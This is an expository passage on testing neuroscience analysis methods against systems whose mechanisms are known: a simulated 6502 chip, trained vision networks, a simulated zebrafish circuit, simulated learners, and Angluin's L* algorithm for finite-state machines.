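Jonas and Kording concede that the games were a poor choice for this purpose because none isolates a single operation. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated one piece of arithmetic at every step. An engineer could write one program that adds without carrying and another that also carries. A lesion that broke only the second program would point to the carry circuit. Jonas and Kording did not do this because neuroscientists can't make an animal's brain perform one elementary operation and nothing else. That is a fair reason if the aim is to imitate neuroscience,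 but it means the experiment tested lesions with broad, uncontrolled behaviours. Lesions might do much better with well-chosen programs.

Some neuroscientists objected that the chip is too unlike a brain for the result to matter. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argues that a processor can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", and the hardware changes whenever the animal learns something. Brains also vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and are the product of evolution.

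Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is also small and deterministic, and experimenters can manipulate it however they like. Lesions are harder to interpret in a brain, because spare circuits can compensate when an important part is damaged. According to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, disabling neurons is also more likely to alter behaviour subtly than to stop it.

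Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. No transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong, because the game was software and not part of the chip. An animal's skills are stored in its brain, so a part that serves only one of them is at least possible. We therefore can't use the chip to estimate how often neuroscientists are wrong when they report a specialised region. The chip results do show that, where different behaviours might share the same basic operations, losing one behaviour and keeping the others is weak evidence of specialisation.

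### Correlations mistaken for roles

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its *tuning curve*, which shows how its firing rate changes with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line the animal sees. Jonas and Kording made tuning curves for transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like a neuron's electrical pulse. For each pixel the console drew, they recorded its brightness and how often each transistor had spiked in the previous 100 time steps. They used *Space Invaders*, which gave the most even spread of brightness levels.

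A few transistors were strongly tuned to pixel brightness. Some were most active at one brightness and less active on either side of it, while others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if a game cleared its memory while the screen was black, every transistor involved in clearing memory would appear tuned to black.

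A careful experimenter would try to break the link between brightness and the stage of the game by showing brightness levels in random order. Jonas and Kording had to use the levels the game supplied, and each game uses only a few colours. Their result is therefore a warning about passive data in particular. But random inputs would not have solved the whole problem, because a part that only receives the result of a calculation can be tuned to brightness as closely as the part that performs it.

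*Granger causality* is a more ambitious use of correlation, which researchers use to infer which brain regions influence which. Let X and Y be the activity of two regions. The analyst first predicts Y from its own past:

Yₜ ≈ a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚYₜ₋ₚ

and then from its own past and that of X:

Yₜ ≈ c₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + cₚYₜ₋ₚ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₚXₜ₋ₚ

X "Granger-causes" Y if including X's past reliably reduces the errors in predicting Y. Despite the name, the test measures only whether X helps to predict Y. In the conditional version that Jonas and Kording used, the predictions with and without X both include the past of the other recorded regions, which removes influences that only pass through those regions.

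*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* analysed five regions of the chip whose functions were already known: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), some of the registers, and part of the *accumulator*, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. For each region, it added up the switching of nearby transistors, giving less weight to more distant ones, and smoothed the totals over time. These totals correspond to a *local field potential*, the combined electrical signal that an electrode picks up from the tissue around it. Using 100 short stretches of each game, it then tested whether activity in one region over the previous 20 time steps helped predict activity in another.

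| Influence | Result of the analysis | Actual design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | Present | Present |
| Registers on accumulator | Present | Present |
| One part of the decoder on the other | Present in *Donkey Kong* | Absent |
| Accumulator on registers | Absent in *Pitfall* | Present |

The analysis also gave an arrow from the decoder to the registers, which fits the design. The false arrow inside the decoder could come from a common cause. The two parts it connects respond to the same instruction, and if one responds slightly earlier, its activity will help to predict the other's. Including the other regions in the analysis can't correct for a common cause outside all five. The missing arrow in *Pitfall* may be a less serious error, because the accumulator can affect the registers but perhaps seldom did so in the stretches analysed.

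An investigator who did not know the design could not have told the true arrows from the false one. Even a fully correct set of arrows would not show what the regions do to the numbers they exchange.

### By-products that look like signals

The same regional totals fluctuated rhythmically, with different rhythms in different parts of the chip. The strength of these fluctuations generally declined with frequency, roughly as a power law. Brain recordings look much the same. Neuroscientists have suggested that regional rhythms help brain areas communicate, and some take a power law as a sign of *self-organised criticality*, in which a system keeps itself balanced between activity dying out and activity growing out of control.

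Jonas and Kording say that neither idea makes sense for the chip. It repeats some operations, so its activity has rhythms, but the particular frequencies and their locations have no function. Although they knew the chip's design, they had wrongly expected its recordings to show much sharper peaks because a clock drives it.

The chip can't work without the rhythm of its clock. A graph of the strength of each frequency does not show which rhythms have a function, because both essential and accidental rhythms appear as extra activity at some frequency. To separate them, an investigator would have to disturb one rhythm without changing the others and see whether the computation is impaired.

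Jonas and Kording also analysed how transistors switch together. Neuroscientists divide a recording into short windows and represent each one as a "word" of zeros and ones showing which neurons fired. In some neural recordings, any two neurons are almost uncorrelated, but large groups fire together much more often than expected by chance. The same pattern appeared in 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of *Space Invaders*.

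Transistors can be only weakly correlated in pairs and still all switch on together far more often than they would by chance. Suppose that each of 64 transistors switches on in 5% of the windows, independently of the others, except that in one window in a thousand they all switch on together. The correlation between any two is then only about 0.02. Yet if the transistors had the same average activity and were fully independent, all 64 would switch on together only about once in 10⁸³ windows. A shared clock, or an instruction that activates many parts at once, could produce this kind of pattern on a chip. Brain researchers hope that such statistics will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip's statistics looked like those of neurons even though the interactions between transistors are very simple.

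When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News. The complaint has some merit. Jonas and Kording say they tested the "naïve use" of these methods, and Medical Xpress (2017) notes that they did not try every available method. They also ran each analysis more or less once. A real laboratory that found a transistor apparently specific to Donkey Kong would presumably test it on another game and soon reject that interpretation.

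Jonas and Kording defend their choice of methods on the grounds that graduate students learn them and published papers rely on them. Brain-like tuning curves, rhythms and correlations also turn up in the microprocessor, where they mean very little, so finding them in a brain is not in itself evidence that they matter there. But the results don't show that a good team would fail to understand the chip if it could use one result to plan the next experiment.

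### True findings that explain little

Some of the analyses gave correct results. To analyse the wiring, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm they had developed to sort neurons into types. It assumes that each part belongs to a hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two parts depends on their types and the distance between them. It then looks for the assignment of types that makes the observed wiring most probable. They applied it to the area of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers.

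One of the resulting groups contained transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. Another contained transistors that control whether the registers read from a shared set of wires or write to it. All these transistors are of one physical type, but the groups correspond to real differences in how the designers connected and used them.

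That result is better than the one from the tuning curves. However, the algorithm returned groups without names, and people who understood the circuit had to recognise the inverters. An investigator of an unknown device would have had only a few clusters of parts with similar connections. The clusters do not show that eight storage circuits together hold one number, or what the chip does with that number.

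The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* looks for a few patterns of activity over time that, added in different amounts, approximate the activity of every part. With six patterns h₁ to h₆, the activity of transistor i at time t is

xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t),

where none of the weights or patterns may be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand, because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret. They then compared the patterns from *Space Invaders* with 25 signals whose purpose they knew.

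One pattern closely followed the chip's clock. Another followed the second signal of the 6502's two-phase clock, which is high when the first is low. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. So the method recovered real and important variables from the activity alone, but Jonas and Kording could identify the patterns only because they had the 25 signals to compare them with. Knowing that a machine has a clock and uses memory is also not enough to work out how it adds two numbers.

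"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" lists several reasons why this analysis could not have gone much further. The recording covered only the start of each game, so it left out much of what the chip can do. The method combines patterns by adding them, but a transistor's output can depend on its inputs in ways this misses. It also can't represent a hierarchy, in which gates make up adders and adders make up an arithmetic unit.

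A critic might say that Jonas and Kording asked for too much. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, makes a case of this kind. It grants that nobody can explain a brain as thoroughly as an engineer can explain a car's ignition, but argues that finding internal variables that track the world, and changing behaviour by manipulating them, are achievements too. For example, researchers have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, used an animal's brain activity to predict where it will go, and erased specific memories.

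Jonas and Kording's standard is demanding. The table of lesions would meet a lower one, since it predicts exactly which damaged chips will start which games. The clock patterns and the wiring groups would count as partial successes, because they are true but incomplete. The descriptions of a Donkey Kong transistor and a transistor tuned to brightness would still fail, because they are false accounts of what those parts do.

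The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks his own field is in a similar position to the lesion study. He told Science News that researchers can attribute functions to areas of the brain, but "we don't actually understand how the brain computes".

Jonas and Kording write that their methods lacked, among other things, a good guess about what to look for, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Engineers who need to check an unfamiliar chip do search for known kinds of components. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan and colleagues, 2014) starts from an unlabelled list of a circuit's components and connections. Its algorithms pick out pieces that might be modules and work out the function of each with techniques that chip designers use to verify their own circuits. The list is much like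 the wiring list for the 6502, but the algorithms rely on definite assumptions about what a digital circuit contains.

### A later test on the same chip

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording returned to the 6502 and asked, more narrowly, whether recordings can reveal which transistors affect which. The wiring list can't answer this because it doesn't distinguish cause from effect.

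They established the truth by experiment. They ran the simulation, changed the state of one transistor, and compared every other transistor's activity with its activity in an undisturbed run. If transistor j behaved any differently within half a tick of the clock, they counted transistor i as a cause of it:

effect of i on j = average of |activity of j after changing i − normal activity of j|

The short time limit excludes most effects that spread through long chains of other transistors. Wang and Kording left out transistors that duplicated the activity of others, and repeated the procedure in 320 periods of a game.

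Causal relationships were rare and changed over time. In the first period, about 300 of some 36,000 transistor pairs had one. At one moment, changing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip, because 452 acts on a transistor connected to the clock circuit. At two earlier moments, changing it affected few or hardly any other transistors. Wang and Kording report that changing transistor 134 affected nothing at the moment when 452 affected so much, despite 134's connections. A single map of influences, such as a Granger analysis produces, would not show how these effects vary over time.

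Wang and Kording then applied several methods to the undisturbed recordings to rank pairs of transistors by how likely they were to be cause and effect. The methods included correlation, Granger causality, and a transformer trained on pairs whose causal relationships were already known. The training pairs came from one half of the chip during *Donkey Kong*, and the test pairs from the other half.

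The score in the table is the *average precision*. For each true cause in the ranking, we calculate the share of pairs ranked at or above it that are true causes, and the score is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of true causes among all pairs, which was under 0.01 in the first period.

| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained transformer |
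|---|---|---|---|
| *Donkey Kong* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| *Pitfall* | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Granger causality did no better than plain correlation on *Donkey Kong* and only slightly better on the other games. It scored a respectable 0.81 for *Donkey Kong* on a more common measure, the chance that a causal pair ranks above a non-causal one. But that measure is misleading when causal pairs are so rare. If a method finds 80% of 300 causal pairs and wrongly picks 10% of the other 35,700 pairs, it will return 240 correct pairs and 3,570 incorrect ones, so about 94% of its findings will be wrong.

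The transformer's scores show that the recordings contained much more information about causes than the standard methods extracted. It also worked on two games that it had not seen in training. But training it required thousands of labelled examples from the same chip, and the labels came from disturbing the transistors one by one. A neuroscientist could train such a system only with a similar supply of known causes. Even a transformer with a perfect score would recover only which transistors affect which others, which is a much lower level of description than registers and adders.

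A survey of datasets for evaluating methods that infer causes, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), includes Wang and Kording's recordings.

### Artificial networks as the test system

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods on something other than brains, but proposes using artificial neural networks instead of a microprocessor. These networks are as open to inspection as the simulated chip and resemble brains more closely. Their units add up weighted inputs from many others and work in parallel, and the networks acquire their abilities by learning. Some networks trained to recognise objects also predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys.

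This partly answers Sejnowski, since a trained network has no separate program either. Lindsay also cites earlier network studies that cast doubt on tuning curves. They found that the tuning of single units matters far less to a network's performance than the neuroscience literature suggests, and that strong tuning can even accompany worse performance. The problem with tuning is therefore not limited to chips. But ordinary artificial networks produce little that resembles local field potentials or oscillations, and Lindsay accepts that they would be a poor test of methods that rely on these signals.

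Nobody knows the algorithm in most trained networks, so there is no correct answer to check a method's results against. Lindsay regards this difficulty as an advantage. People who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, much as Jonas and Kording chose the number of patterns they found easiest to interpret. People who know the answer may also design methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect.

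Lindsay would test a method's answer with a further experiment instead of comparing it with a specification. In one example, a network classifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. An analyst uses a method that tries to separate the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation works, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits, so the analyst removes them and checks.

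Lindsay would grade the outcome on four levels. At the first and lowest level, the results are empty or impossible to interpret. At the second, they offer some intuition but suggest no next step. At the third, they lead to a new experiment, and at the fourth, that experiment confirms them. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every outcome, including failures.

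Lindsay's procedure would be a real improvement on running each analysis once, but how much a confirmation is worth depends on the experiment. A researcher who believed in the Donkey Kong transistor could correctly predict that disabling it in a second 6502 would stop the game again, and would discover the mistake only by trying another program that needed the same operation. The same result can also fit several quite different explanations, as it might if removing the noise patterns improved a network's accuracy at recognising digits. With a known system, researchers can check their conclusions against the specification, which Lindsay's procedure does not allow, and so find errors that no one thought to test for.

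Some evidence suggests that neuroscience methods work better on trained networks than on chips. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* observes that researchers who study the internals of language models use much the same techniques, including tuning curves and lesions, and have found many units that they can interpret and manipulate with predictable results. The essay attributes the difference to engineers deliberately keeping the levels of a computer separate, so that programmers don't have to think about transistors. Training instead adjusts all the parts of a network together to improve its behaviour, which may tie their activity more closely to what the network does.

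Methods for studying language models overlap closely with those of neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *linear probes*, which try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity using a weighted sum, are essentially the same as a technique for analysing brain scans. It also reports that current methods usually explain only a narrow set of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons. Finding and adjusting a meaningful unit goes further than Jonas and Kording's methods got with most of the 6502, but is still well short of the description of the chip that students learn.

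## Accurate prediction without the right mechanism

Most of the methods Jonas and Kording tried on the microprocessor describe a system's parts or the links between them. Neuroscientists also build complete models of brain areas and rank them by how well they predict recordings. Brain-Score, for example, ranks artificial networks by how well they predict the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys. Researchers often infer that the model that predicts best has the mechanism most like the brain's. If networks with feedback connections predict this activity better than those without, that seems to be evidence that the brain relies on feedback.

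Two groups have tested whether accurate prediction shows that a model has the right mechanism, using systems whose mechanisms they knew. One group used vision networks and the other a simulated fish. In both tests, the models had to predict recordings of internal activity, so the researchers had much more evidence than the systems' outputs alone.

### Vision networks in place of a brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) started with the Brain-Score data in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. In three of the four visual areas they examined, networks with very different designs scored almost the same, with a standard deviation below 0.03. Either the networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores don't distinguish good models from bad ones. To find out which, they replaced the monkey with an artificial network whose *architecture* (the kinds of operations it performs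 and how they connect) was known.

Han and colleagues used six architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its activity feeds back into earlier steps. The other two were a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across patches of the image and within them. In each test, one trained network stood in for the brain, and the six candidates included a second network of the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights (except for the MLP-Mixer, where the second network was an exact copy). A real experiment would be harder, because these networks have no noise, the researchers could record 3,000 units in a layer, and the right architecture was always among the candidates.

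They scored the candidates in two standard ways. In *linear regression*, the analyst shows both networks the same images and predicts the response y of each unit in the target from the responses x₁ to xₚ of the units in one layer of the candidate:

y ≈ β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The analyst fits the weights β on some of the images and predicts the responses to the rest. The score is the median correlation between predicted and true responses across the target's units, using the candidate's best layer.

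*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, has no weights to fit. It compares the two networks' views of which images are alike. Let X be a table of the candidate's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the target. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

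Regression is less strict than CKA. Suppose the candidate has two units that carry independent signals of equal strength, and the target has the same signals but with the second ten times stronger. Regression corrects the difference with a weight of 10 and gives a perfect score, while CKA gives about 0.71.

Regression ranked the right architecture first for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest. Some layers of ResNet18 were best matched by CORnet-S. ResNet18 has no recurrence, so anyone who trusted the ranking would have wrongly concluded that it has feedback connections. The mistake is partly understandable, because a loop that runs three times computes the same thing as three identical layers in a row. But ResNet18's layers have different weights, so it is not a loop written out in this way. Han and colleagues point out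 that neuroscientists have argued for recurrence in the brain's visual pathway partly because recurrent networks predicted the activity of its neurons better.

CKA did better and ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some wrong ones came close. To measure how close, Han and colleagues defined an *identifiability index*:

index = (score of the match − mean score of the mismatches) / (score of the match + mean score of the mismatches)

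If the right architecture scores 0.80 and the wrong ones average 0.70, the index is 0.10/1.50, or about 0.067. An index of zero means the right architecture did no better than the average wrong one. A positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification, because a single wrong architecture can still outscore the right one. If one of the five wrong architectures scored 0.82 and the other four scored 0.67, they would still average 0.70 and the index would be unchanged.

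For every target network, the index was considerably higher with photographs and computer-generated objects than with textures and noise. Brain-Score uses textures and noise to compare models of the first two visual areas. The texture set had only 135 images, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000, so its size may explain part of the difference.

Identifying a general type of architecture is a more realistic goal for these scores than finding a candidate that matches the brain in every detail. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact architecture. The two families' CKA scores did not differ significantly for seven layers of one target, the convolutional network ResNet34, or for seven layers of another, a transformer. Scores varied so much within each family that a researcher who tried only a few networks could easily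 have picked the wrong family.

### A fish with a known circuit

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a system closer to an animal, a simulated zebrafish larva called simZFish, and had all of its equations. Like a real larva, simZFish turns and swims along with the scene around it when the scene drifts.

The part of the circuit they tried to recover has 36 units. Eight units in a region called the early pretectum receive motion signals from the eyes. Another 24, in the late pretectum, combine the signals from both eyes, and four command units control swimming and turning. An early unit changes gradually:

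new activity = (1 − α) × old activity + α × input from the eyes,

where α is 0.01 when the fish is resting and 0.002 when it is swimming. A late unit has no memory. Its activity depends only on the current activity of the early units, mostly through a weighted sum in which positive weights excite it and negative ones inhibit it.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 400,000 samples, one per millisecond, while the fish watched moving stripes. The four conditions were outward motion in both eyes, inward motion in both, and two in which the eyes saw opposite motions. The researchers trained models on three conditions and held back the fourth. Each model predicted the next 256 milliseconds of activity, and its score was its average error on a scale where activity runs from 0 to 1.

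They first tested the true circuit as if it were a candidate. With the signals from the eyes supplied at every step, its error was as small as the computer's arithmetic allows. When they set those signals to zero, the circuit did worse than a naive baseline that repeats each unit's last activity (they call this baseline the mean). Suppose an early unit in a resting fish has a steady activity of 0.5. Without input, the equation above reduces that activity by 1% at each step, so the true circuit predicts 0.04 after 256 steps (0.5 × 0.99²⁵⁶). But the stripes are still moving, so the real activity stays near 0.5, as the naive baseline predicts.

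Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that the true mechanism is "practically non-identifiable" from past activity alone. This fairly describes the error score, which ranked the true mechanism below an obviously false one. But setting the signals to zero is equivalent to giving the circuit input in which nothing is moving. If the circuit had instead received signals based on a guess that the current motion would continue, it would presumably have beaten the baseline.

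They searched for models automatically by having Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash write prediction programs. Each program was a revision of an earlier one, and the search favoured those with low errors on the familiar conditions. They ran one search with only a description of the task and another that also included the circuit's wiring diagram. The table compares the best model from each.

| Error | Without the wiring diagram | With the wiring diagram |
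|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Impulse response, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Impulse response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both models made nearly perfect predictions on familiar stimuli. The model without the diagram beat the best established forecasting methods almost tenfold, so a researcher with only these data would have had good reason to accept it. On the new stimulus, however, its error was about 2,800 times larger.

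The other measures compare the model's mechanism with that of the true circuit, which is possible only because the true circuit is available. For connectivity, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated, in both the model and the true circuit, how much a small change in each unit would alter every unit one step later. The error combines the differences over all pairs of units. Using the wiring diagram reduced it more than 30-fold. For the impulse response, they switched units fully on and followed the activity for 256 steps as it died away. The wiring diagram reduced this error more than 5-fold.

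### Why the recordings allowed a false circuit

The model without the diagram got the mechanism of the late pretectum wrong. It predicted the late units largely from their own previous activity, although in the true circuit they respond to the early units and have no effect on each other. The predictions were still accurate because activity hardly changes from one millisecond to the next.

More data of the same kind might not have exposed it. The activity of a late unit is always a fixed function g of the early units' activity. Suppose one model predicts the late unit's next activity correctly from the early units, and a second model adds an extra term to the same prediction:

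c × (late activity − g(early activity))

In the recordings the bracket is always zero, so the two models make the same predictions for any value of c, whatever the fish is watching. Yet the second model contains a connection from the late unit to itself. To rule out that connection, an experimenter would have to change the late unit's activity while leaving the early units alone, as the impulse-response test does.

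This also limits a remedy that Lueckmann and colleagues recommend, ranking models mainly by their errors on new stimuli. Even without the diagram, this ranking would certainly have shown that their best model was wrong, but that model was unusually bad on the new stimulus. Among the 50 highest-scoring models from the same search, the median error on the new stimulus was 0.008, far better than 0.14, while the median connectivity error was 7.58, hardly better than 8.33. Most of these models predicted fairly well on a new stimulus despite having the wrong connections.

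The connectivity measure may slightly underrate the models. Lueckmann and colleagues calculated it for states in which all 36 units are equally active and the eyes send no signal. A swimming fish may never be in such a state, in which case the models had no chance to learn what happens there.

### How much the wiring diagram gave away

The second search received a lot of help. Its instructions divided the units into the three groups and named the visual signal that drives each early unit. They also stated that the late units depend only on the early ones and not on their own past, which the recordings could not settle. A table listed which of the eight early units connect to each of the 24 late units.

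Part of the fall in connectivity error therefore follows directly from the instructions, because a program that obeys them can't contain false connections among the late units. The search still had to find whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how a unit combines its inputs. The signs it found for the connections between the early and late pretectum were correct, and the relative strengths were nearly correct. This is informative because anatomists can often see that two neurons are connected without being able to tell what the connection does.

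The search did not find the circuit's equations. In the true circuit, most late units pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. In the best program, each late unit has its own small neural network, which behaves much the same way but has many more parts. On the grades used for the Sinclair calculator, the search could predict outputs on new kinds of input and identify roughly what each unit does, but it started with much of the map.

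Lueckmann and colleagues compared a search given all this information with one given none, so it isn't clear which parts mattered most. Their diagram was also completely accurate. A diagram traced from a real brain will have errors, and a search that rules out a real connection because the diagram omits it may do worse than a search with no diagram.

Other kinds of prior knowledge can help in a similar way. In *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021) supplied the signs of the connections in simulated retinal circuits and recovered most of the connections and their strengths from inputs and outputs. Without the signs, the method failed. When they had few images, random checkerboards worked better than photographs. Han and colleagues found the reverse for noise, so neither kind of image is best for every system.

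### Many settings, one rhythm

Even a correct wiring diagram may not determine the connection strengths if the data are less detailed than the fish recordings. The standard example is a small circuit in the stomach of crustaceans, in which three types of neuron fire in bursts, one after another, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed that many different settings of a model of this circuit produce much the same rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, which adapts their model, describes it as three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. All versions of the model had the same wiring and differed only in the properties of the cells and synapses.

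*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a simpler model with 15 adjustable parameters. Across a collection of circuits whose cells start and stop firing in the same order, with similar relative timing, seven of the parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values. Someone who knew the wiring and had a good recording of the rhythm would have had little idea of those seven values.

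These circuits produce similar but not identical rhythms, so they are not behaviourally equivalent. A more precise recording, or an experiment that disturbs the rhythm, might distinguish many of them. Lueckmann and colleagues had a noiseless record of every unit under several kinds of input, which helps explain why they could recover strengths.

### Finding the source of simulated choices

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran the same kind of test using only behaviour as evidence. In their task, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. To get a vision network's choice, the analyst finds the two pictures that produce the most similar internal responses and picks the third. Analysts usually improve the predictions of people's choices by first fitting weights that mix the network's responses, much as in linear regression.

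Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and then used each one to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. They refitted all 20 networks to each artificial data set and checked whether the network that had generated it made the best predictions. With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 4.2 million choices, it still did so less than 80% of the time.

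The analysts repeatedly misattributed other networks' choices to one network, CLIP ResNet-50. Networks that had needed large changes to imitate people were the hardest to recognise, presumably because the fitting procedure penalises large changes and so made those changes difficult to reproduce. Less flexible weights let the analysts identify the source more reliably, but made all the networks worse at predicting human choices. Choosing the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have made the networks harder to tell apart.

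Simulated learners have given a much better result. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tried to recover two learning strategies from choices between options that sometimes pay a reward. The first, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each option. After choosing an option and receiving reward r, it updates that estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. The second, a version of *actor-critic* learning, keeps one estimate of how much reward to expect overall and a separate set of preferences among the options. The analysis saw only the choices and rewards.

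ATLAS does not start with a list of strategies. It trains small neural networks to predict the choices, and penalises them for every internal variable they use and every channel between variables. The channels that stay open form a diagram of which variables exist and which ones affect which. Because early data fit several such diagrams, ATLAS keeps a varied group of networks and designs the next experiment to make them disagree. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance whether each option will pay on each trial. Its score is the average, over all pairs of networks i and j, of

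ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢⱼ is the average log-probability that network j assigns to choices simulated by network i. The program flips entries in the table one at a time and keeps a change if the score rises.

Éltető and colleagues first tried the design method on pairs of Q-learners that differed only in learning rate. If one option gives a reward five times in a row, a learner with α = 0.2 raises its estimate from 0 to 0.67, while one with α = 0.05 reaches only 0.23. After 100 rewards both estimates are above 0.99, and further rewards don't help distinguish the learners. The designed experiments switched the rewards at about the point where the two learners' choices became similar. For this pair, they also left out one reward in the middle of a run, and did so in all ten repetitions of the design process.

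The full method recovered the correct diagram in all eight runs for each strategy after 100 designed experiments. With random rewards, it needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. With rewards that drifted slowly, as in many laboratory studies, it needed 1,000 for the Q-learner and never matched this success rate for the actor-critic learner. Éltető and colleagues also checked whether the internal states of the recovered model and the learner stayed matched as both ran, which is close to the strong simulation that Calude and colleagues defined. The match was significantly better with 100 designed experiments than with 100 random ones.

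Behaviour alone can be enough to recover an algorithm's variables and the connections between them, at least for learners this small. Random experiments eventually recovered them too, which suggests that choosing the experiments mainly reduced the amount of data needed. The assumption that a strategy has few variables and few connections was also important, and it happened to be true of both learners. An earlier study had used the same two strategies to test this type of network, so they were not an especially demanding choice.

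Noise is another difficulty with real subjects, who sometimes press the wrong button. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports reliably recovering a simulated decision-maker's model in a simple perceptual task when the noise added after each decision was low to moderate.

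## Structural hypotheses that make a mechanism recoverable

ATLAS recovered two learning strategies from choices alone, partly because it assumed that a strategy has few variables and few connections. If researchers instead assume that a system belongs to a precisely defined class of mechanisms, they can sometimes prove that only one member of the class fits certain data, apart from differences that could not affect the data. The mechanism is then *identifiable* from those data. Such proofs exist for finite-state machines and for one type of neural network. Computer scientists have applied the finite-state machine methods to bank cards, internet software and part of a modern processor.

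### The L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm for identifying an unknown finite-state machine using two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the investigator chooses an input sequence and sees what the machine outputs at the end. In an *equivalence query*, the investigator proposes a complete machine to a teacher who knows the true one. The teacher either confirms that the two are equivalent or provides a *counterexample*, an input sequence for which their outputs differ.

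L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode idea that two histories can share a state if no continuation separates them. Nobody can try every continuation, so the investigator keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation she has tried. The lecture notes *DFA learning* call the histories *access words* and the continuations *test words*.

Suppose the box contains the two-state pulse counter, which reports whether the number of pulses so far is even or odd.

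1. The investigator starts with one history, no pulses, and no continuation. The box reports "even".
2. She tries every way of extending this history by one input. There is only one, a single pulse, and the box then reports "odd". No row in the table looks like this, so one pulse must lead to a new state, and she adds a row for it.
3. She extends the new row. After two pulses the box reports "even", which matches the row for no pulses. No extension now leads to anything new, so the table is *closed*.
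4. She reads a machine off the table. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and each pulse switches it from one to the other.
5. She makes an equivalence query with this machine, and the teacher confirms it.

Three reports were enough only because the teacher confirmed the answer. Suppose the counter is faulty and reports "odd" only after 1, 4, 7 pulses and so on. Its first three reports are still "even", "odd" and "even", so the investigator would propose the same two-state machine. The teacher might then give three pulses as a counterexample, since the proposed machine reports "odd" after three pulses and the counter reports "even".

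She adds two and three pulses to the table as histories. The rows for no pulses and two pulses match, since the box reports "even" both times. But one more pulse produces "odd" in one case and "even" in the other, so these histories cannot share a state. The table is *inconsistent*, and she repairs it by adding "one more pulse" as a column.

| History | Report | Report after one more pulse |
|---|---|---|
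| No pulses | even | odd |
| One pulse | odd | even |
| Two pulses | even | even |
| Three pulses | even | odd |
| Four pulses | odd | even |

The table now has three different rows, and three pulses lead back to the first row. She correctly proposes a three-state machine. In the version of L* set out in *Learning Automata* (2024), the investigator repeats both checks until the table is closed and consistent, and only then makes an equivalence query.

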